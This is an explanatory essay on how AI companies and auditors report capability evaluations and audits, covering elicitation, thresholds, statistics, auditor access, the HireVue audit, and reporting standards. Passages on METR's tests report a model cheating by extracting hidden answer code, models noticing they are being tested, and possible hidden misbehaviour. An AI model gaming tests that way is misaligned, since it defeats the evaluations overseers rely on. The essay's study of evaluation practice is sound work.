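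In the most extreme example, Meta concluded from low scores on its own hacking tests that models were far from dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests but let the models use tools and reason step by step, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model was not dangerous, but that Meta's results gave the company no grounds for that conclusion. Running the tests without tools was a design flaw. Meta kept the same method in a later version but listed this as a limitation, which at least gave readers a reason to discount the scores.

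Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that poor elicitation can hide a large amount of ability, but they can't support the post's broader conclusion that companies report substantially weaker abilities than their models have.

A score also depends on which version of the model was tested, particularly which safeguards were on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a recent example. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests that could enable biological misuse, and it also screens conversations with separate software. SecureBio asked the model for help evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. An early variant with the conversation-screening software switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, it supplied an updated variant that refused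 every request, also with that software off. Variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

A report that said only that "GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request" would have been true of the full product from the start, but it would have hidden that nearly all the protection in the early variant came from one layer. SecureBio avoided this by stating which safeguards each variant had.

### The score that would have changed the conclusion

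Even with all these details, a reader may not be able to tell from a score how dangerous a model is. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Stein-Perlman points out that o3 did well on all four biology tests OpenAI reported, and matched or beat human experts on three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put the model just below the danger threshold, or which results would have put it above.

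OpenAI's hacking evaluation had the same problem. OpenAI said its models didn't do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles to be dangerous. But its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI hadn't said how many a model would have to solve to be dangerous.

Google compares its results with internal "alert thresholds", which it sets in advance, well below the level at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of 12 hard hacking challenges, and its overall results triggered one of these alerts. Google disclosed this and said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. But it didn't publish the score that triggers an alert or the score that would indicate real danger, so readers can't tell whether solving 5 of the 12 challenges would have changed Google's conclusion, or whether it would have taken 10.

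Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but according to Stein-Perlman it mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. In one case it also dropped an important qualification. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that models had become so good at a set of biology tests that it no longer considered the tests a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it said only that its models were below the threshold on those tests. Someone who read only the second report would have been reassured by scores on tests that Anthropic had already dismissed.

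Developers have reasonable arguments for how they interpret results, but these don't justify keeping their reasoning private. Reed and colleagues accept that the science is immature and that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They suggest that developers publish examples of results that would worry them, and remain free to change their minds. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that tests exaggerate how useful models are in practice because they don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so it makes sense to set thresholds high. The commenter still agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency was a problem.

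OpenAI has addressed part of this criticism. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) puts the tests used to assess each level of biological risk in their own sections, apart from "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which tests the conclusion depends on, but they also need to know what score would have changed it. Readers of Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro have a similar need. The report defines critical capability levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and outsiders can't check whether a model has reached a level until that definition is translated into test scores.

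### Statistical choices

In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which led to an early dispute over how to interpret a safety result. OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students tasks related to creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that the differences were not statistically significant.

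That conclusion depended on a correction for making many comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. But a study that makes ten independent comparisons has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons each result has to meet a threshold of 0.5%.

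The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that this correction was too strict for a study of a safety risk. OpenAI itself had noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only thing it measured.

Both sides had a point, because a company that measures enough things without a correction will eventually find a danger that isn't there, but the correction also makes real dangers harder to detect. In a safety study, missing a real danger can be the more serious mistake. With about 25 experts in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.8 standard deviations at the 5% threshold. At 0.5%, the effect has to be about 1.0 standard deviation for the same chance of detection. GPT-4 could easily have given experts a smaller benefit that missed the threshold, so "not significant" was weak evidence that it gave no help. Readers could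 argue about this only because OpenAI had published the size of the differences and explained the correction, instead of reporting only "no significant uplift".

Developers sometimes leave out even the number of questions in a test. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it. The model's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford checked the system card for details of OpenAI's internal hallucination test and found that it didn't include the number of questions. With 200 questions, the margin of error around 4.2% would be nearly three points either way, so a change to 2% could easily be noise. The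 margin would shrink to about half a point with 5,000 questions, which is too small to explain the change.

OpenAI did give this kind of detail for a new biology test in the GPT-6.2 card two months later. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Stephen Turner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the test asks a model to predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments and uses 21 results from seven academics. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 correctly, its score would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 83%. Readers who know the sample size can calculate this interval and treat the score with suitable caution.

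## What is lost when the conditions of the audit are not reported?

A company can report that "independent auditors found no serious problem" after very different audits. The auditors may have spent three months with the finished product and the company's internal records, free to publish whatever they found. Or they may have spent an afternoon typing questions into an early version, under a contract that let the company veto their report. Someone who reads only that sentence can't tell which kind of audit took place.

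To interpret an audit's findings, a reader needs to know what the company asked the auditors to look for, which version of the system they had, how much of it they could see, how many people worked on the audit and for how long, and what the contract allowed them to publish.

### How much a clean result can rule out

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it in a certain way. If n trials are independent, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

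(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33% | 28% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 30 trials without a failure, a system could still be failing almost one time in ten. After 300, it could still fail about 1% of the time, which may be too high for a popular product. If people use the product in the way that was tested a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. If a report omits the number of trials, readers can't infer an upper limit on the failure rate from a clean result.

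The security company Irregular tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model could find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. The main text of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a 0% success rate on the hardest challenges without giving the number of challenges. A note under the chart adds that there were nine, so the true rate could be as high as 28%. The model solved 5 of the 44 easiest challenges. If it had the same success rate on the hardest ones, it would still have failed all nine about a third of the time.

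The same card reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found "no confirmed instances" of the model sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, but it doesn't give the number of runs. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of sabotage would be about 6% if there were 50 runs and about 0.06% if there were 5,000.

Even when a report includes n, the rule can make readers too confident. Three hundred trials made from 30 prompts, each reworded ten times, may provide little more evidence than 30 trials. If the testers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. The trials also have to resemble real use. In 3.2% of its unprompted runs, the institute saw signs that the model had identified the run as a test, and it advised readers to interpret the results cautiously. An attacker also searches for a prompt that works rather than choosing prompts at random, so a low failure rate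 in ordinary use is weak evidence of safety against attack.

### What the testers could see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort audits by how much access the auditors have to a system. With black-box access, auditors can send the system inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer can. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Grey-box access falls in between, and might include the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

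| Access | What testers can do | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run sets of questions and search by trial and error for prompts that cause harm | Rare failures nobody thought to test for, and skills that the model refuses to show |
| Weights | Calculate which inputs would push the model towards a harmful answer, study its inner workings, and retrain it | Faults in the training data or in the developer's methods |
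| Internal documents | Check how the developer built and tested the model, and aim new tests at known weaknesses | Anything the developer didn't write down or share |

A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will refuse them in a query-only test, so the testers may not find out whether it can answer them. Testers with access to the weights can train the model a little further so that it stops refusing, then ask again. If it then answers well, the first test measured its tendency to refuse rather than its ability to answer.

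Testers who can only query a system also can't distinguish the model's own behavior from the effects of the filters around it. SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol avoided this problem because, according to OpenAI, the system's filters for dangerous biological content were switched off.

Readers need to know what access the testers had in order to judge what they could have found. This is true whether or not deeper access is better, which is disputed. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Three of them worked for Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and would benefit from deeper access.

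Internal documents can matter even if nobody runs a new test. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material from Anthropic, and its original review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Testers who could only query the model could not have checked much of the reasoning.

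Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" so that readers can see how much an audit relied on the company's word. They consider the first level the best of current practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

### Which version, and how much time

METR's recent work for Anthropic shows how much these details can change the meaning of a reassuring sentence. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it couldn't do so without more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. "METR found that the model is unlikely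 to automate research" would be an accurate summary, but readers couldn't tell from it that the tests had failed to establish an upper limit.

METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. It based its assessment mainly on background information and what Anthropic told it, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member.

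Readers also need the date of the audit. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, its system card included observations METR (2026) had made by September 23 about a snapshot, which METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR stated this openly and referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. Without that note, most readers would assume METR was describing its latest view of the finished model.

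According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. They want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that helps employers choose among job applicants. Applicants record answers to interview questions and play short games, and algorithms score the results. HireVue's use of facial analysis had already drawn heavy criticism and a complaint to the FTC when it brought in ORCAA, an auditing firm led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticizing algorithms.

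ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that in April and May 2020 the firm examined a single use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, including students. The software scored candidates in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked them. The top-ranked candidates advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

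ORCAA stressed that its audit was not comprehensive. It left out custom assessments, which HireVue builds to predict results that a particular employer cares about, such as sales. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a case that would raise hard questions about fairness, and it warned that the chosen case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

The auditors interviewed HireVue's staff, one of its clients, a fairness researcher and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They ranked the concerns that came up, reviewed HireVue's documents and drew up a list of remedies with the company. They accepted HireVue's word on which remedies it had carried out.

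Their main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had considered whether the software, while meeting fair-hiring standards, could predict the scores that candidates would get from trained human reviewers or psychometric tests. The finding was narrow because ORCAA had not considered whether high scorers turn out to be good at the job.

The audit also found that the software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they had too little content, and that this happened more often to some ethnic groups than to others. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers, such as "I don't know". It started scoring these automatically, which closed the gap. Other work was unfinished, including a study of whether regional accents affected scores.

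In a press release on January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted this finding but changed its opening words from "The assessments" to "[HireVue] assessments". In the original report, "The assessments" meant the ready-made ones ORCAA had examined. The change made the finding appear to cover everything HireVue sold. The next sentence of the release does mention the assessment for early-career candidates, but calls it "a representative use case". The release doesn't mention that ORCAA had excluded custom assessments.

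In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021), Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit. Engler argued that a partial quotation and misleading phrasing suggested that ORCAA had found no bias across HireVue's many assessments. But the audit, Engler wrote, hadn't examined the assessments that had drawn criticism, which used facial analysis or predicted job performance. Engler couldn't quote ORCAA's report to prove this, because HireVue let people download it only if they agreed not to share it.

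Engler was right about the predictions of job performance. His point about facial analysis is weaker, because ORCAA's report lists it among the concerns people raised and notes that HireVue was already phasing it out.

HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied mischaracterizing the results, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. The company also told The Markup that it had made the report public and that its press release had specified the scenario ORCAA looked at (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021). Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the scenario overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates take.

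The two sides also disagreed about who had kept the audit narrow. Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. Zuloaga said that HireVue had been open to any kind of audit and that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one case. It isn't clear from ORCAA's report which account is right, and O'Neil declined to comment. The Markup reported that ORCAA hadn't looked at the software's code or training data, though Zuloaga said HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access in any way.

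Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, sided with neither HireVue nor Engler. He told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue released the results should be considered alongside the lack of legal standards for audits. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms, said HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

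HireVue's defense has some merit, because anyone who read past the quotation would have learned that the audit concerned early-career hiring. But the omission is material, because an employer about to buy a custom assessment for its sales staff would still have thought the audit applied, and would have had to sign a legal agreement to find out that it didn't.

### METR's report and OpenAI's summary

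A more careful summary can also leave out a lot. In a June report, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model can complete half the time. The model kept cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

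| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given, since METR's tasks aren't reliable at this length |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

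The system card that OpenAI published two weeks later includes a one-paragraph summary of this work. OpenAI labels the summary as its own and links to METR's report. It keeps METR's conclusion, the cheating, and the warning that the measurement wasn't robust. It also discloses that METR used information from OpenAI. This is what it drops or weakens:

| METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|
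| Three estimates, from 11 to more than 270 hours | No estimates |
| More detected cheating than in any public model METR had tested with the same software | An "unusually high" rate |
| Access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | Nothing about access |
| A non-disclosure agreement, with OpenAI's approval required before publication | Nothing about the contract |
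| A focus on what the model can do, not on whether its aims are safe | No such limit on the scope |
| A warning that if later models misbehave less, they may have learned to hide it | No warning |

OpenAI added that the cheating may have come from training the model to follow instructions and persist with a task. It marked this explanation as its own belief, but a hurried reader could mistake it for part of METR's findings.

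Leaving out the three estimates is defensible because METR itself distrusted them, though their 24-fold spread would have shown readers how inconclusive the test was. Leaving out the contract terms matters more. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review hadn't changed the report's conclusions or tone. A reader who knows all this may well trust the result, but readers can't judge that from OpenAI's summary because it omits these details. METR's report also omits how many people worked on the evaluation and how long they took.

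Anthropic avoids part of this problem by printing METR's own text in its system cards. METR writes the first draft, Anthropic can review and edit it, and METR signs off on the final version. But many readers will read only the executive summary, which omits the conditions. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026) states that "external testing" by METR produced findings consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Readers would be unlikely to guess that METR had relied mainly on background information and on what Anthropic told it.

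Three weeks later, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks over ten business days. It noted that it had not tried to verify whether the model met any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic writes that its measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". The opening of the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR as one of the outside evaluators that tested the model before release, but doesn't mention what METR tested or found.

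## What should a report state, and how much do published reports leave out?

OpenAI's summary of METR's work left out the terms of METR's access and contract. Several groups of researchers have studied how common such omissions are by listing what a report should contain and checking published reports against that list.

### What a report should contain

Staufer and colleagues propose a reporting template called an audit card, which deals mostly with the circumstances of an audit. They based it on 25 earlier papers about AI evaluation. Its three general principles are that auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations throughout a report. Suppose auditors use written questions to judge whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. They should explain why they chose that test, state their assumption that good written answers mean useful help,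 and acknowledge that the questions don't show whether a novice could follow the advice.

Under the template, auditors should also report who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Their description of what they evaluated should include "obsolescence criteria", meaning changes to the system, such as further training, after which readers should stop relying on the findings. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada adds that evaluators should state whose use of the model a test is meant to represent, such as a typical user's or a malicious expert's.

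McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard, STREAM, to cover the test itself. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six categories. The criteria apply only to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, though many would suit a hacking test equally well. The table shows what the criteria would have required in the invented case, where the developer's system card gave a single score of 56% beside the undergraduates' 60%.

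| STREAM category | Some of the details required | What the developer would have had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which results would rule a dangerous skill in or out | The agreed rule that the model must score below 60% in every run |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | Number and type of questions, and how they were graded | 100 short-answer questions, and who or what graded them |
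| Model elicitation | Model version, safeguards and prompting methods | Safeguards off and no tools |
| Model performance | Margin of error, number of runs and results under other conditions | The runs that scored 41% and 71% |
| Baseline performance | How the human test differed from the model's | The undergraduates could search the web |
| Results interpretation | How the results support the conclusion, and any notable disagreements | The evaluator wanted further testing |

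These additions would have shown the official that the model beat the undergraduates once it could search the web, as they could. STREAM also requires developers to predict how models will do on the test in the near future, and to state how long they had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, developers can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

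In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a shorter summary that links every score to its benchmark, scoring rule and prompting method. They argue that the original template for model cards doesn't do this because it predates general-purpose AI. The card they filled in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, had no scoring rule for six of the 11 benchmarks, no safety results and no outside risk assessment. The card shows these gaps as empty cells, whereas a reader could easily overlook them in a long technical paper.

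### How published reports scored

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports that developers and outside evaluators published on advanced AI systems between 2023 and 2025. For each principle and feature, a report got two points for comprehensive information, one for minimal information and zero for none. The overall average was 0.86.

| Feature | Average score (out of 2) | Reports with at least minimal information |
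|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 | 12 of 20 |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 | 20 of 20 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 | 20 of 20 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 7 of 20 |
| Integrity, including selection and payment | 0.15 | 3 of 20 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 | 18 of 20 |

The reports described tests much better than they described the terms on which the auditors worked. No report got more than one point for access or integrity. The three that scored on integrity mostly did so by describing contracts with people who took the tests for a human baseline, rather than with the auditors. None of the 20 gave obsolescence criteria. One expert the researchers interviewed suggested two reasons why reports include little about how companies select evaluators: time pressure, and the authors' belief that the technical details are enough to show that a test was good.

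Governance frameworks rarely covered these gaps. Of the 21 the researchers examined, which included laws, voluntary standards and companies' own policies, eight called for details about integrity and only two for details about access. Those two were the EU's rules, including a draft code of practice, and an international scientific report on AI safety. The researchers scored each item yes or no, so a brief recommendation counted as much as a detailed requirement.

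The three-point scale for reports is also crude. Eighteen reports earned points for review and communication, but only six described any review of the work. The others presumably earned theirs for other items under that heading, such as contact details or definitions of key terms. The 20 documents also had different purposes. The lowest average, 0.22, went to papers introducing new models from Mistral and DeepSeek, which unsurprisingly contained less about auditing than an evaluator's report. The choice of document mattered even within one company, as four from Google ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

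In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test partly met a criterion if the report included the minimum details, and fully met it if the report also included most of the further details that STREAM recommends. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one test, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what results would have changed the conclusion.

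The combined score of 16 out of 23 makes the reports look more complete than they were because it takes the best reporting from all three. If three reports each met a different third of the criteria, their combined score would be 100%. Google's best-reported test at least partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and Anthropic's met 11 of 23. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test but 8 of 22 for another.

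The companies also left out different things. On versions of the same virology test, Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no confidence intervals.

Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests separately, then all three settled any disagreements and asked the companies to comment. They acknowledged that others might reasonably score some items differently. All three had helped write STREAM, the list they were grading reports against. They deliberately chose companies with unusually detailed reports, and noted that some others had published too little to assess or nothing at all. The average report from that period was therefore probably worse.

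### Gaps in a database of 102,000 results

The *Evaluation Cards* project, which published its findings in June 2026, uses software to look for gaps on a much larger scale. Its database contains about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, drawn from leaderboards, testing software and contributions from researchers.

The project treats each combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule as one entry. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, the software checked only for the maximum length of the model's answers and its temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. This is a low standard, since someone could know both and still not know what prompts or tools the testers had used. For tests of AI agents, the software also checked for the plan and limits of the evaluation, which every entry for those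 tests lacked.

But a developer may have published a detail that is missing from the database. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic details, and the developers' entries contained 0.0%. Perhaps developers publish none of these details with their scores, or perhaps the scores in the database came from sources that don't list them.

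The project's measure of documentation has a similar weakness. The median benchmark had three of 28 fields (10.7%) filled in. However, only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a detailed card, which software generates from published papers and other sources. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore seems to reflect mainly the missing cards, and it is weak evidence of how well creators documented their benchmarks.

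The project also found that 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party, often an outsider rather than the model's developer. On MMLU-Pro, a popular test of knowledge and reasoning, 95.5% of the models had only outsiders' results and 1.5% had only their developer's. Results from the developer alone were more common on benchmarks for AI agents (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%). Whoever reports a score, readers have more reason to trust it if someone else has got a similar one.

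When several organizations reported scores by the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Those 94 cases make up only 7.2% of all pairs with results from more than one party, probably because many of those parties hadn't reported comparable scores.

Some of the differences were large. Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, one organization reported 20.9% and another 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same model.

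The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose a model gets 80% of a large pool of questions right, and two testers each give it a different random sample of 100. The two scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

### Can outsiders check the claims?

Two studies presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 graded individual claims instead of whole reports. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. Chaudhury judged the claims on six points and found only 21%, or about 13, directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to relevant information about the evaluation.

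The sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were independent and chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%. Claims from the same document probably share some faults, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project that began at Stanford. Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims to be well supported and 20.1% to be unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, fewer were judged well supported (26.3%) and more unsubstantiated (28.1%).

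These results don't conflict with Chaudhury's, because a developer can present good evidence for a claim without releasing everything outsiders need to check it. Anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, so Mahule's percentages may not apply to the largest companies. Neither study shows that the remaining claims were false. If a developer writes that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests but doesn't publish the requests, outsiders can't check the number, though it may well be right.

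### What a missing detail shows

These studies all measure how much reports leave out, not how often those reports mislead readers. A count of blank fields gives every omission the same weight, even though a missing temperature setting will rarely change an official's decision and the missing 71% in the invented case would have.

To find out whether an omission is material, researchers would have to recover the missing detail, show it to competent readers and see whether they changed their minds. Reed and colleagues did the first step when they added human scores to Google's chart. They picked that example because it showed how much a detail can matter, so it isn't evidence of how often omissions are material. A random sample of omissions would be better evidence, but developers would have to supply the missing details.

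A misleading report can also score well on a checklist. The developer that ran ten safety tests and published only the four its model passed could give the exact model version, settings, number of questions and margin of error for all four, and earn a high mark for completeness. A grader who has only the published report can't deduct points for tests it doesn't mention. The *Evaluation Cards* project warns of a related risk it calls "safetywashing", in which developers treat a high completeness score as proof that their evaluations were good.

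Readers could notice that six tests were missing if the developer had publicly listed all ten before running them. The project's database has a field for a link to such a plan, but it is empty for every benchmark.

### Trial registration in medicine

Medical researchers have publicly registered trials for more than two decades. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, requires them to name a trial's primary outcome (the main measure of whether the treatment works) and any secondary outcomes.

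*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of them registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered before publication, only two (8%) did.

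Registration could explain the drop by limiting which result researchers can present as the main one. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after the trial, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for why positive results became rarer. About the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo before 2000 (60%) and afterwards (64%), so tougher comparisons don't explain the change. Journals' preference for positive results doesn't easily explain it either. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials. Either could have contributed, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration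 caused the change.

The dates are another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, and the study required only that they be registered before publication, so some may have been registered when they were already well under way.

Registration also doesn't stop researchers from changing their outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the plan made before the trial, taken from its protocol or registry entry. They accepted changes that the article declared, but 58 of the 67 articles (87%) still had discrepancies that needed correcting. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

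Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print the letters it accepted, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* said it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a trial's main results.

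The *Annals* has a point, because Goldacre and colleagues didn't assess whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusions. The 87% therefore doesn't measure how many articles misled readers, and neither does the 96.5% in the AI database. But outcome switching is often more than careless record-keeping. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined how switching affected statistical significance, and switching favored significant results in half the trials.

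Without the protocols and registry entries, nobody could have identified the switched outcomes. Even with them, checking each trial took between one and seven hours. A public registry of AI evaluations would likewise do little good unless someone compared it with the published reports.

### Reporting checklists in medicine

All five journals in the *COMPare* study endorsed CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, first published in 1996. Like STREAM, it lists the details that every report should include.

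*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 studies of how well reports of 16,604 trials followed the CONSORT checklist. (The lead author is not the Turner who studied antidepressants.) Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the review's strict 1% level. In one of those five, reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain properly how the trial had kept recruiters from knowing which treatment the next patient would get.

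None of the 50 studies was a randomized experiment, so journals that endorsed CONSORT may already have been better edited. A journal could count as endorsing the checklist merely by recommending it in its instructions to authors. Three of the review's authors also led the group that maintains the checklist, though they concluded that reporting was still inadequate and that journals weren't giving authors a clear message.

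Reporting improved slowly, even on simple items. CONSORT includes a diagram that accounts for every patient from recruitment to analysis. Thirteen years after the checklist appeared, only 263 of 469 trials (56%) included the diagram, according to figures cited in *The effect of the CONSORT statement*. In one small field, trials of a type of dietary fiber, reporting improved significantly on 15 of 36 items after a new version of CONSORT came out in 2010 and did not change significantly on the other 21 (*Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*). Reporting might have improved without the new version.

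### Have AI developers adopted the standards?

There is little public evidence that developers have adopted reporting standards such as STREAM and audit cards. No leading developer appears to have announced that it uses either, and *Evaluation Cards* described most such standards in 2026 as "proposals on paper".

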